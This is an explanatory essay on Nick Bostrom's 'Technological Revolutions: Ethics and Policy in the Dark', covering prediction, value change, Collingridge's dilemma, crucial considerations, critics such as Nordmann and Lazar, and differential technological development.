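# Nick Bostrom's "Technological Revolutions: Ethics and Policy in the Dark" and policy under deep uncertainty

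## The essay, its occasion and the problem it sets

*Technological Revolutions: Ethics and Policy in the Dark* (2007) is an essay by the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom on how to assess technologies that may transform society but whose long-term effects are unpredictable. People who fund, regulate, build or vote on such a technology may want to act rightly, but they cannot tell what will come of it. Bostrom wrote the essay for a book on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Very little of the problem is specific to nanotechnology, however, and policy-makers now face the same questions about artificial intelligence.

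Bostrom had put the problem most plainly a year earlier, in a précis titled *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* (2006). He asked what morality requires of this person, what it permits, and what she would have to find out in order to know. He thought applied ethics had little to offer her, because ethicists had written at length about war, euthanasia, abortion and the duties of doctors but almost nothing about technological revolutions, which arguably change more lives than any of these. That is a little unfair, since the German philosopher Hans Jonas had built an ethics of responsibility for the far future around modern technology in 1979. But it is probably about right as a description of the advice an engineer or a civil servant could easily find in 2006.

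Bostrom has a background in theoretical physics, computational neuroscience and logic as well as philosophy. He directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in 2024. The essay came out seven years before his best-known book, *Superintelligence*, and is related to other work he was doing at the time. In *The Future of Humanity*, which he circulated as a draft in 2007, Bostrom (2009) complained that people treat humanity's future as a topic for idle speculation, even though their beliefs about it shape real decisions.

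Bostrom published the same line of argument in several places under different titles. A précis of the essay appeared in May 2006 in the journal *Nanotechnology Perceptions*. The full essay followed in *Nanoscale*, a collection edited by Cameron and Mitchell (2007), who recruited both ardent supporters and vocal critics of nanotechnology. Bostrom (2007) also contributed a chapter, *Technological revolutions and the problem of prediction*, to another collection that year, *Nanoethics*. PhilArchive, a repository of philosophy papers, lists the essay as another version of that chapter. The Future of Humanity Institute's catalogue also places the essay in a third volume, on the ethics of East and West.

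Bostrom's essay has six parts. The first is an introduction, and the next three cover research into the ethics of new technologies, unpredictability, and strategy in science and technology policy. The last two concern whether people deliberating about a technology should take fewer or more considerations into account.

### What counts as a technological revolution

A technological revolution is a dramatic change brought about fairly quickly by the introduction of a new technology. *Technological revolution*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, adds that the change must affect important social structures, so a product that merely sells well does not qualify. Bostrom uses "technology" broadly, and *Nick Bostrom*, an introduction to his work, quotes a passage in which he includes techniques and institutions as well as machines. Bostrom (2009) attributes most of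 the important differences between people today and their ancestors to technology.

In the précis he tells four stories, with hardly any comment, and leaves the reader to work out what they have in common.

About eleven thousand years ago, people in and around Mesopotamia took up farming. Population exploded while nutrition and quality of life got worse, at least at first. Much later, denser populations led to far faster cultural and technological development. An observer who judged farming by its early centuries would therefore have condemned it, but might well have praised it if they had judged it by the cities and sciences that followed. It is also hard to identify anyone who decided to make the change, since it was quick only relative to human prehistory and no single forager ever faced a choice about whether to adopt agriculture.

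The inventor's purpose for printing did not limit its later uses. Johannes Gutenberg's movable type, which Bostrom dates to 1448, made it possible to mass-produce the Bible. It also contributed to the Renaissance, the Reformation and the scientific revolution, and helped bring about mass literacy. A few centuries later, publishers used an improved version of the same technique to mass-produce *Mein Kampf*. Even someone in Gutenberg's workshop who foresaw that books would become cheap would not have known which books people would print.

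The atomic bomb grew out of three decades of research on the structure of the atom and quantum mechanics, which physicists had pursued mostly out of curiosity. The Manhattan Project turned their results into a weapon in a race to build one before Hitler did. German physicists never came close to a bomb, but the people in Los Alamos could not know that in 1943, and each of them had to decide based on a guess about what the Germans were doing.

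Bostrom's last case runs from Sputnik to the internet. The Soviet launch in 1957 led the United States to found the defence research agency now called DARPA, which built ARPANET, the computer network that grew into the internet. Bostrom repeats the common but mostly legendary story that the network's designers meant it to survive a nuclear attack. In fact, the project's managers wanted researchers to share scarce computers, and Paul Baran did the work on attack-proof networks at the RAND Corporation. Bostrom's example still holds, because on either account nobody was aiming at online shopping or social media. He added in 2006 that the internet's long-term consequences remained to be seen, so this is the only one of the four cases being judged while the revolution is still under way.

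The list has a weakness, because Bostrom chose four technologies that he knew had transformed society, while the person in his problem has only a technology that *may* do so. Other technologies, such as supersonic passenger flight, fell short of what was predicted for them. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* distinguishes two things that were called nanotechnology. One was the steady improvement of materials, which hundreds of companies were already selling or developing. The other was the hope of personal factories the size of a microwave oven that would turn raw matter into laptops, or into new weapons. Only the second looked like a revolution, and nobody has built such a factory. Bostrom wrote only that *if* nanotechnology will eventually amount to a revolution, then its ethicists should study the earlier ones. But the four cases can teach only what happens once a technology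 has succeeded, so they don't help anyone tell which candidates will succeed.

### ELSI research

By 2007 governments' standard response to such worries was to fund research on a technology's ethical, legal and social implications, known as ELSI research. The money often came from the same budget as the technology itself. The model came from the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the complete human DNA sequence. When it began in 1990, its American funders set aside a few percent of their budgets for questions such as who may see a person's genetic data. Similar work then grew up around computing and brain science.

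The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which President George W. Bush signed in December 2003, required the national nanotechnology programme to set up research on ethical, legal, environmental and other societal concerns. The Act lists among these concerns the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and to develop artificial intelligence that exceeds human capacity. According to Bioethics Today's *Nanoethics*, such research received $42.6 million a year, roughly what the US genome project had spent on similar research in a decade. That was a large sum for the humanities, though much of it may have gone to education. The New Atlantis puts spending on the whole American nanotechnology programme at about $1.4 billion a year, so the share would be only about 3 percent.

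Bostrom explains the demand for this research historically, according to LessWrong's summary of that part of the essay. Since the Enlightenment, people had believed that science needed freedom from society's moral judgment to flourish. Then the harms of some technologies became obvious, theorists began to doubt this arrangement, and their calls for ethical analysis gave rise to bioethics, computer ethics, neuroethics and nanoethics.

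Another, less lofty motive was to spare an industry a public backlash. Lin (2005), in *In the context of nanotechnology*, warned that the biotechnology industry had ignored public worries about genetically modified food, and that the resulting backlash had crippled progress and sunk share prices. Thompson (2008) describes how outrage over such crops grew into a global movement to block nearly all biotechnology outside medicine. The two motives call for different research. A study meant to find out whether a technology will do harm can succeed by recommending that work on it stop, while research meant to prevent a backlash succeeds if the public stays calm, whether or not the technology later does harm.

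In the précis, Bostrom is agnostic about ELSI research. He asks whether it will produce important findings, whether it will significantly affect policy, regulation, research priorities or public attitudes, and whether any such effects will be for the better or for the worse. He answers that it is "too early to tell". A good answer to one question does not guarantee a good answer to the next. A sound finding may go unread, and one that regulators act on may delay a useful medicine or drive the work to a country with laxer ethical standards.

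Twenty years later there is some evidence, but it is inconclusive. Defenders of the genome programme can point to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which forbids American health insurers and employers to discriminate on the basis of genetic data. But its sponsors had first introduced such a bill in 1995, and patients' groups lobbied for it throughout, so it is unclear how much the funded scholarship contributed. A deeper reason for doubt is that ELSI researchers have to anticipate effects before they can assess them, and the four historical cases suggest that contemporaries would have anticipated very little. Bostrom proposed imagining that people had carried out the same kind of assessment on the eve of farming or printing, and considering how it would have fared. He expected this to make assessors more modest, and more alert to effects on culture, the balance of power,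 what people want and the size of the population.

### Three difficulties

In the abstract, Bostrom names three difficulties in assessing a technological revolution in its early stages. The first is that its long-term effects are unpredictable. The second is what he calls the problematic role of human agency in bringing revolutions about. It is unclear how far anyone decides on them, and so how much one person's choice can change what happens. A physicist who refuses to work at Los Alamos, for example, may change only who does the work. These two problems are also familiar from ordinary politics, though on a smaller scale.

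The remaining difficulty is that a technological revolution can change the values people use to judge it. Bostrom writes that such revolutions change the material conditions of life and also reshape culture and "even – perhaps – human nature". This would be a problem even if forecasting were perfect and one government had full control. Suppose that government must decide whether to adopt a technology. By its citizens' current values, adopting scores 4 and declining scores 6. But the government knows that people who grow up with the technology will care about different things, and by their values adopting scores 9 and declining scores 2. So the government should decline if it uses present values, but adopt if it uses the values that adoption would create. No further fact about the future can settle the choice, because the disagreement is over which values to use, and the choice itself determines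 which values people will later hold.

The obvious reply is to use present values, since the people deciding have no others. But by the same reasoning, foragers could have ruled out farming, writing and most of what their descendants prize, and few of those descendants would accept that decision. Bostrom also suspected that such judgments reflect a good deal of attachment to the way things are. In 2006 he and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test to check for this. Someone who thinks that raising some human trait would be bad is asked whether lowering it would be bad too. If she says yes, she needs a reason for thinking that the present level is the best one. The test can expose a prejudice in favor of the present, but it doesn't settle which values she should hold.

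Judging a technology by the values people hold after it arrives is no safer, because a technology that made people content with whatever it did to them would always pass the test. The sociologist Steve Fuller, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, thinks the main existential danger is that people come to want the world they think most likely, because wanting it makes them feel secure. Psychologists call this adaptive preference formation, and it can begin before the technology arrives.

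Changes in population add a further complication. Suppose farming replaced one million people at a welfare of 10 each with a hundred million at 6 each. Average welfare would have fallen, but total welfare would have risen from 10 million to 600 million. Whether that was an improvement depends on whether the average or the total matters, and philosophers disagree about which does.

LessWrong's entry seems to go too far in saying that the power to rewrite human nature directly is completely new, on the ground that earlier revolutions changed people's relation to the natural world but not people themselves. Herding changed human bodies: the ability to digest milk in adulthood spread among peoples who kept dairy animals. The promise of deliberate control is not new either. *Open Questions in the Ethics of Convergence* (2007) reports that leading scientists were already talking of taking charge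 of human evolution in the early days of recombinant DNA research. Bostrom's "perhaps" is better judged, and the difficulty does not depend on the stronger claim. It can arise from a change in what people want, which printing brought about without any change to their genes.

*Forecasting Ethics and the Ethics of Forecasting*, a paper on nanotechnology, draws a more radical conclusion from the same facts. It argues that because nobody can know what values and choices future generations will have, nobody can have a duty to anticipate such transformations. The principle that a duty requires the ability to carry it out is sound enough, and it rules out a duty to predict. But it is compatible with the weaker duty that Bostrom's précis points to, which is to know that a technology may change values and to watch for such changes.

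### Risk and deep uncertainty

Specialists in long-range planning use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the possible outcomes, their probabilities or their value. The term comes from decision research, not from Bostrom, but it closely fits the "dark" of his title.

Under ordinary risk, unlike deep uncertainty, the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known. For example, a casino might charge $1 to roll a die and pay $12 for a six. The player can list all six results, give each a probability of 1/6, and work out that she gains 12/6 − 1 = $1 per roll on average. She may well lose on a given roll, but she knows exactly what risk she is taking.

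Suppose an official in 1969 must decide whether to pay for a network that lets distant computers exchange messages. She cannot list the results, because other people will invent most of the uses later. She has no record of similar cases from which to estimate probabilities. If someone described a world in which anyone can publish anything to everyone, her colleagues would disagree about whether they wanted it.

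The official can always assign some probability to an outcome if, like a strict Bayesian, she treats probabilities as measures of a person's confidence. But an equally sensible colleague could assign a very different one, neither could show the other to be wrong, and the decision might depend on whose number was used. The outcomes missing from her list are a worse problem, since she cannot weigh a possibility that has not occurred to her. One of them might be what Bostrom elsewhere calls a crucial consideration, a fact or argument that would overturn her conclusion instead of adjusting it.

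## What can be foreseen, and which considerations should count

An official who cannot list every outcome of a technological revolution may still know something about what the list is missing. Bostrom thought that people overlook some effects of a revolution more easily than others. In *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions*, he writes that the further technologies a revolution makes possible are perhaps the most important of these easily overlooked effects.

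### Effects through later inventions

Bostrom makes this point in a single sentence of the précis, so the reasoning here is a reconstruction. A new technology affects people directly when they use it, and indirectly through what it helps others invent. Direct effects usually resemble something familiar. A bookseller in 1450 could have guessed that printing would make books cheaper and put some scribes out of work. To foresee the indirect effects, he would have had to know what the new readers would discover. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can know this, because anyone who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it.

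An invention's indirect effects can also far exceed its direct effect. Suppose an invention does 1 unit of good or harm directly, and that it and each of its successors lead to three more inventions of equal importance. After four rounds it has 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 successors, so its direct effect is less than a hundredth of the total. Suppose also that a forecaster guesses each link correctly 70 percent of the time, which is generous. Her chance of getting a chain of four links right is 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. Her forecasts are therefore worst for the latest inventions, which together do most of the good or harm. She also cannot assume that a useful invention will have useful successors, since the atomic bomb is a distant successor of the printing press.

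This arithmetic overstates the indirect effects, because later inventions have many causes. Physics needed glass-making and universities as well as printed books, and it might have developed a few centuries later without printing. If so, printing added only those extra centuries of physics. The indirect effects are then smaller but no easier to predict, since the forecaster must also work out when physics would have developed without printing.

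What people will eventually be able to do is somewhat easier to foresee than how they will choose to use that ability, as Bostrom argues in *The Future of Humanity*. That paper refers readers to the 2007 essay for more on technology and uncertainty. One way to foresee capabilities is what Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, calls theoretical applied science, which uses established physical laws to work out what a machine could do before anyone can build it. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky did this in 1903, when he calculated that a rocket could reach orbit, 54 years before Sputnik. But he could not have calculated that Americans would respond to Sputnik by founding an agency that built a computer network.

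It is harder to predict when a technology will arrive than what it will be able to do. Bostrom lists three forecasts of the singularity, an extremely abrupt acceleration of technology that proponents usually expect machines smarter than people to cause. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good expected it before 2000, in 1993 the novelist Vernor Vinge expected it before 2023, and in 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected it by 2045. Bostrom remarks that the expected date had receded by roughly one year per year. Kurzweil has not changed his date since, so the pattern has stopped for now.

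### Degrees of predictability

Because of this record, some people would give up forecasting. In a 2001 paper on nanotechnology and society, Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz called predictability "irrelevant" to preparing for the future. They thought a society needs a base of knowledge, an ability to learn from experience, close attention to the present and institutions that can adapt.

Bostrom replied that each of these depends on prediction. Experience is a guide only if the future will resemble the past in the relevant way. Watching the present helps only if present trends will continue or otherwise indicate what comes next, and designing a resilient institution requires predicting what kinds of shock it will meet. He agreed that flexible plans, and policies that do acceptably well across many futures, are often a good idea, but he thought they were only part of the answer, since there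 may be traps that people can avoid only by seeing them in advance.

Bostrom is right that Crow and Sarewitz's proposals rely on predictions, but this counts against them less than it seems to, because they denied the need for *accurate* prediction and the predictions he finds are mostly coarse. Planning a fire brigade requires predicting that houses will keep catching fire and that water will put the fires out, but not which house will burn. The dispute is therefore about how detailed a forecast has to be to be useful, which depends on the kind of disaster. Coarse forecasts are enough for fires, which are frequent and local, so that a brigade can learn from the last one, but they are not enough for a disaster that can happen only once.

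Bostrom treats predictability as a matter of degree. Someone who cannot say what will happen may still be able to rule out a scenario, have grounds to think one scenario more likely than another, or at least show that someone else's probabilities are unreasonable. By this standard, *Forecasting Ethics and the Ethics of Forecasting* goes too far in denying that anyone can have reasonable grounds for large claims about the future. Bostrom's modest examples were that computers would become faster, materials stronger and more diseases curable. He had good grounds for all three predictions in 2007, and they have held up.

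The distant future is sometimes easier to predict than the near future. Bostrom's example is a traveller whose location is hard to guess one hour into her journey, but who will almost certainly have arrived after five. He similarly thinks humanity is unlikely to stay forever within the narrow band of technological development it has occupied so far. Suppose that in each century humanity has a 2 percent chance of leaving this band, either by going extinct or by advancing far beyond it. The chance of still being inside it is then about 13 percent after a hundred centuries (0.98¹⁰⁰) and about 1 in 24,000 after five hundred. As Bostrom notes, the conclusion holds only if the chance of leaving per century doesn't shrink quickly towards zero. It is also of limited use to someone deciding whether to fund nanotechnology, because she would want to know in which direction humanity will leave the band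 and whether her decision affects that.

### Collingridge's dilemma

People learn more about a technology's effects over time, but usually too late to change it easily. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can easily change a technology, but they don't know enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time they know, firms have built factories for it and other people have arranged their lives around it, so change is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the first years of the twentieth century thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads, which the commissioners could see and road-builders could reduce. Nobody could then have made a convincing case for restricting cars because of exhaust fumes or suburban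 sprawl. By the time someone could, millions of people lived in places where they needed a car.

The dilemma is a tendency with exceptions. Refrigerators and spray cans all over the world contained the main chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, yet in 1987, only two years after scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole, governments agreed to cut these chemicals by about half. In 1990 they agreed to phase them out. It helped that a handful of companies made most of the chemicals and could develop substitutes.

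Collingridge's remedy was to prefer technologies that people can correct later, and to look hard for mistakes. This is sensible, but it supports Bostrom's point that even flexible policies rest on predictions. Suppose a safety feature costs $1 million at the design stage and $100 million once the product is in every home. If there is a 0.5 percent chance that people will need the feature, waiting costs $0.5 million on average, which is less than adding it at the design stage. At 5 percent, waiting costs $5 million on average. An official who waits without estimating the chance is acting as though it were below 1 percent.

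### Leaving considerations out

If forecasts of remote effects are so poor, perhaps people should leave those effects out of the discussion. Bostrom discusses this option in the part of the essay on limiting the scope of deliberation, and the opposite option in the part on expanding it.

There is a good practical case for limiting which considerations count. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk he gave at Oxford, Bostrom (2014) imagined a secretary in the university's computer science department who sets up a mailing list so that her colleagues no longer have to enter every address by hand. By making the department more efficient, she may slightly hasten artificial intelligence, and if its early arrival is dangerous, that could be the list's most important effect. Bostrom told the story to show how hard it is to judge even small actions by all their consequences. It also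 shows why an ordinary organisation cannot make decisions this way. It could never approve a mailing list or settle an argument about one, because an advocate can always suggest a remote effect that is large enough to support her side and that her opponents cannot test.

Bostrom gives the convention against ad hominem arguments, which attack a claim by way of the person who makes it, as an example of an existing rule that excludes relevant information. The usual objection to such arguments, which he accepts as a narrow point about logic, is that the truth of a scientific claim doesn't depend on who makes it. But no scientist checks every claim against the primary evidence. All of them rely on textbooks, articles and conversations with colleagues, and they have to judge which sources to trust. Who funded a study, what its authors' careers depend on and whether they have an ideological bias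 are all relevant to that judgment. Bostrom suggests that the convention has wide support because experience has shown that discussion tends to degenerate into personal feuds when people may attack one another freely.

One argument for limiting the scope of deliberation is that it may be reasonable to exclude a whole class of arguments, even though some of them are good, if people are bad at telling the good ones from the rest or behave badly when allowed to use them. Courts do something similar when they keep a jury from hearing about a defendant's earlier convictions. Speculation about the far future might also be excluded, since it is easy to produce and hard to refute, and it can make every present concern look trivial.

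The scientific convention against attacking a rival's motives is a weaker precedent than it seems for forbidding a committee to discuss remote effects. Scientists can still repeat a rival's experiment, so the convention rarely hides an error for good, but the committee would have no comparable way of discovering remote effects. Journals also offer a gentler alternative to silence by requiring authors to declare who paid for their work, which gives readers the information without a quarrel. A ministry could likewise keep remote effects out of its routine hearings on factory permits and pay a separate group to study them.

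### Crucial considerations

A narrow discussion could miss a crucial consideration, one that would overturn a conclusion rather than adjust it. Bostrom imagines a hiker in a forest who is fine-tuning her course and working out how much water she can pour away to lighten her load. Then she notices that the magnet in her compass has come loose, which makes her corrections useless because she has no idea which way is north.

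Several such considerations can arise in sequence and support opposite conclusions, which Bostrom calls a deliberation ladder. One of his examples, which goes back to Drexler, is whether a government should fund nanotechnology. The first argument is that it should, because the technology could bring better medicine and clean energy. The second is that armies and terrorists could use it to make new weapons, so the government should not fund it. The third is that somebody will develop it eventually, so responsible people should be the ones to do it. The fourth is that those people are already ahead, and more money would only leave them less time to prepare for the dangers. The fifth is that nobody will prepare seriously until a large project has begun, and an early project takes longer to finish, so the government should start at once. Bostrom adds further reversals, about which technology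 should come first and about keeping the goodwill of scientists, and he sees no reason to think that the ladder ends there.

Bostrom suspects that ladders like this are most common for people who try to do the most good for everyone, however far in the future. Someone who wants a healthy family and a decent career meets fewer of them, because billions of people have already pursued those aims and learned from the results.

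The chance of having overlooked an important fact can justify dropping a policy that is probably good. Suppose a ministry values a policy at +10 compared with doing nothing, but thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it has overlooked a fact that makes the policy worth −60. The expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4, so the ministry should drop the policy.

Nobody has any basis for the 20 percent. The policy breaks even when the chance of having missed something is one in seven, about 14 percent, and the ministry cannot tell a 10 percent chance from a 20 percent chance. The −60 is also a guess, and the overlooked fact might favor the policy. If there is also a 20 percent chance of a different fact that makes the policy worth +80, the expected value becomes 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 80 − 0.2 × 60 = +10, the same as the ministry's original estimate.

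The sum is more useful for deciding whether to look for the fact before acting. In the simpler case, suppose an inquiry would certainly find the bad fact if there is one. The ministry could then drop the policy and score 0 instead of −60.

| Chance of the bad fact | Value of adopting now | Value of inquiring first | Gain over the better of adopting now and doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +6.5 | +9.5 | 3 |
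| 10% | +3 | +9 | 6 |
| 20% | −4 | +8 | 8 |
| 30% | −11 | +7 | 7 |

The ministry does not know which row it is in, so it cannot tell whether to adopt the policy now. But the inquiry is worth at least 3 units in every row, provided it is reliable. An inquiry that would find the fact only half the time is worth 2 units at a 20 percent chance and nothing at 30 percent, because at 30 percent the ministry would be right to drop the policy even if the inquiry found nothing. With that proviso, the table supports Bostrom's tentative advice to avoid hasty steps, especially irrevocable ones, and to invest in more analysis. He also suggests that a startling new argument should change one's estimates by less than it first seems to warrant, since more such arguments will probably follow.

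### Nordmann's objection

Critics of nanoethics thought that ethicists were devoting people and money to fantasies. In *If and Then*, the German philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) criticised the debate over whether nanotechnology should one day free human beings from their physical and mental limits. He objected equally to those who welcomed this prospect and those who feared it, because both treated an implausible future as though it were on its way.

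According to *Against nanoethics*, a blog post about his argument, Nordmann saw the main trick as a slide from "if" to "then". An ethicist begins by saying that *if* a certain technology is possible, society will face a grave question. A few pages later, the ethicist has dropped the "if" and treats the question as one that needs an answer now. The ethicist has confused the chance of a problem given the technology with the overall chance of the problem. If there is a 2 percent chance of a working nanofactory within fifty years, and a 90 percent chance that such a factory would cause a crisis, then the chance of a crisis from this source is 0.02 × 0.9 = 1.8 percent.

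Bostrom mostly avoids the slide. He keeps the "if" in the précis, but in *The Future of Humanity* he writes that nanotechnology "will have wide-ranging consequences" for manufacturing, medicine and computing, and adds only in a note that there is no consensus on whether its most ambitious form is feasible.

Nordmann also argued that ethical concern is "a scarce resource", which ethicists should not waste on incredible futures while present developments need their attention. On nanotechnology he looks largely right. Nobody has built the nanofactory, whereas in 2008 researchers in Edinburgh found that long carbon nanotubes, a material already on sale, could cause asbestos-like damage in mice. But his rule would have failed badly on superintelligence, which Bostrom was also writing about at the time. It looked incredible in 2007, so an ethicist who followed Nordmann would have ignored it.

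One reply to him is that a severe enough outcome deserves preparation even if it is unlikely. This is correct, but the same argument works for any disaster, however fanciful, if it is bad enough, and it relies on the kind of probability that the ministry could not supply. Michelfelder (2011), in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines*, gives a reply that does not depend on probabilities. She draws on the history of environmental ethics to argue that speculation can reveal neglected values, help people see an issue in a new way and raise questions that nobody would otherwise ask. This is a good reason to have some speculative ethicists, but not to have many.

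The disagreement is narrower than it appears, because Bostrom himself suggests that people who have lost hope of finding a stable view about the far future should put more weight on near-term aims.

### Lazar's technological horizon

The philosopher Seth Lazar has tried to find a middle course for AI. He accepts that forecasters have a poor record, but he thinks AI companies can deploy new systems too quickly for ethicists to wait for harm to appear. In 2025 he proposed that ethicists work within a "technological horizon", the range of possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they know of present AI and institutions. Within that range, he asks which features of a plausible successor to today's systems would make harm or benefit more likely, given the firms, laws and customs around it, rather than what will happen all things considered.

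Lazar's main example is the AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out complex tasks without direct supervision. He left open whether agents would stall for years, come to use a computer as well as a competent person, or surpass people, and he recommended studying how each outcome would affect society. By the end of 2026 agents could often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so they had not stalled. An ethicist who had prepared for all three outcomes would have lost only some time, and would have been better prepared than one who had counted on a stall.

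Lazar thinks this kind of work is most worthwhile where progress is fast, discoveries reach the public quickly, outcomes could be very good or very bad, and designers can still change something. These conditions explain better than Nordmann's rule why ethicists could neglect the nanofactory, since nobody was making rapid progress towards one. But AI would also have failed to meet them in 2007. Someone who applied them then would have started thinking about superintelligence only when progress became obvious, and Collingridge would expect control to be getting harder by that point.

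As evidence that anticipation works, Lazar points to algorithms that help make decisions such as who gets a loan or a job. Researchers warned early that these could discriminate against minorities, and the harm has so far been smaller than their warnings might have suggested. Lazar credits the warnings, and he may be right, but the harm would also have been smaller than expected if the researchers had exaggerated the danger.

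A more serious limitation of Lazar's method is that it holds institutions roughly fixed, while a technological revolution changes them by definition. He holds them fixed because the number of possible futures grows very quickly if everything can vary at once. Lazar asks whether truly transformative AI lies within the horizon or beyond it. His method can help an ethicist study how agents might change hiring at existing firms, but it would be much less useful for studying an economy in which agents ran most of the firms.

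## Whether anyone can steer technology, and why the order of inventions matters

Predicting what a technology will do is of little use to people who cannot change the outcome. Bostrom doubted how much control anyone has over whether a technological revolution happens, but his 2007 essay's discussion of strategy in science and technology policy makes sense only if somebody can influence how a technology develops. In *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions*, he hoped that people who studied earlier revolutions would become "more sophisticated, and perhaps more humble" about how a person or group could have a predictable good influence. He also thought they might look beyond single inventions to the institutions that collect information, set funding priorities and carry out decisions.

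No such institutions existed when people took up farming. Today a research council can refuse a grant, but this achieves little if another country funds the same work a month later.

### "If we do not build it, someone else will"

People who work on dangerous technologies often say that if they do not build them, someone else will, so they may as well go ahead. They assume that a rival is able and willing to build the technology whatever they decide, and that nothing important depends on when it arrives, who has it first or what else people have invented by then. Those who conclude that they *should* build it also assume that the rival's version would be worse.

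Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter from a 1991 book that Drexler wrote with two colleagues, includes a story that makes the rival seem plausible. A Japanese group builds the first assembler, a machine that would put products together molecule by molecule, and keeps the details secret. A French laboratory soon builds another on somewhat different principles, and the United States follows a year later with military money. But in the story, even short-sighted funding agencies start paying for such projects once they have seen one work, so the Japanese group has a reason to hesitate. Building the first assembler speeds up the rivals, which makes them a poor excuse for going first.

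Sometimes the developers of a technology have no rival. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb. He left in late 1944 when he learned that the Germans had given up on theirs, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. Human cloning is a longer-lasting example. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys about twenty years later, but nobody has credibly reported cloning a person. Many countries forbid it and few people want it.

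Two firms can also become rivals because each believes the other is one. Suppose each would gladly stop if the other did, but is sure the other will not. Both go ahead, and each takes the other's progress as proof that it was right. According to *Resisting technological inevitability*, a study of the delivery drones run by Google's sister company Wing, governments and communities are disempowered by the stories they hear and repeat about unstoppable technology. People in Canberra complained for years about the noise of Wing's drones. Wing stopped delivering there in 2023 but kept expanding in the United States, so the residents may have affected where Wing flies its drones, but they did not end its deliveries elsewhere.

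Even if a rival really would build the technology, the decision whether to build it may still affect when it arrives, what other inventions exist by then, who controls it and how well everyone else has prepared. People who race a rival already accept this. Anyone who wanted the Allies to have the atomic bomb before Hitler thought it mattered a great deal who had it first.

A funder who expects others to do a piece of work can leave it to them. According to Open Philanthropy's (2015) notes on a conversation with him, Bostrom thought that AI research of near-term relevance would probably get funding anyway. He thought problems that arise only with human-level or superintelligent AI were more likely to be neglected, so it made sense for philanthropists to put more of their money there.

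### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom finds one version of inevitability plausible. In *The Future of Humanity*, he proposes the technological completion conjecture, that people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology", provided that scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease". He compares research to pouring sand into a large box. How people pour determines where the piles grow first, but if they keep pouring, the sand eventually fills the whole box. A field that nobody funds will still benefit from better instruments and theories developed elsewhere, until even a tiny effort is enough to succeed.

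The conjecture is about capabilities, not particular technologies. Flight is a capability, and balloons and aeroplanes are two ways of getting it, so a world with balloons but no aeroplanes would not be a counterexample. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, a short reference entry, leaves out the words "important basic" and extends the claim to every technological capability that the laws of physics allow. This broader claim is much harder to believe, because a single useless capability that nobody developed would refute it.

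Bostrom points out that even the careful version could be false in two ways. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop a capability but never do so, even though research continued. Human cloning could turn out to be an example of the second, if it counts as important and the bans last.

The conjecture doesn't specify when or in what order technologies will be developed. Small paper lanterns rose on hot air in China well over a thousand years before a balloon carried people in 1783, so "eventually" may be far too late to matter to any official now alive. The conjecture also doesn't imply that people will use a capability once they have it.

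Bostrom also says that people can think technology matters greatly without accepting a strong form of technological determinism. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of AI disaster scenarios, defines the strong form as the view that technology develops by its own internal logic and dictates social change. Bostrom allows much more room for accident. He thinks that if history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might come at another time and place, or there might be only a slow trickle of inventions. Even if people eventually obtain every important capability, the results may depend on the order in which they obtain them, as well as on laws, customs, individual choices and chance.

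The order of inventions can even determine whether the conjecture's condition holds. If somebody uses a weapon that can kill everyone before people have invented a defence against it, research stops and the remaining possible technologies are never invented.

*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that determinism is common in the present debate about AI. Its examples are the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects advanced AI to end in disaster, the investor Marc Andreessen, who expects markets to produce progress, and the research institute DAIR, which expects AI to entrench existing inequalities. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks governments could still prevent the disaster through unprecedented cooperation, and DAIR calls for resistance from below. Their views don't seem determinist in the strong sense, because each gives people a reason to try to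 steer AI.

### Differential technological development

Even if people cannot permanently prevent a dangerous technology, they may be able to have a defence ready when it arrives. In Nanotechnology Now's *Nick Bostrom interview* (2001), Bostrom urged the public to support a world order that could regulate dangerous uses of nanotechnology at least until adequate defences existed. He named the idea in *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper about risks of human extinction or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

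In that paper, Bostrom argued that people probably can't prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because the world has many independent powers and no ban is completely effective. Some violations of a ban are tolerable for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single violation could be catastrophic for a self-replicating machine capable of destroying the natural environment. He thought people can influence how quickly technologies develop and perhaps in what sequence. He therefore recommended differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that they arrive in a safer order. In biology, this would mean speeding up work on vaccines, drugs and sensors while delaying the development of biological warfare agents.

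One step in the 2002 paper looks weak. Bostrom considered work neutral if it helps attack and defence equally, but thought such work was an advantage when responsible countries did it. Every country considers itself responsible, so each could use this exception to justify joining an arms race.

Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" in 2002, but neither the abstract nor the précis of his 2007 essay uses it. The précis does advise watching for later inventions, which is a step towards the principle, because anyone who wants to change the order of inventions must first know which ones lead to others.

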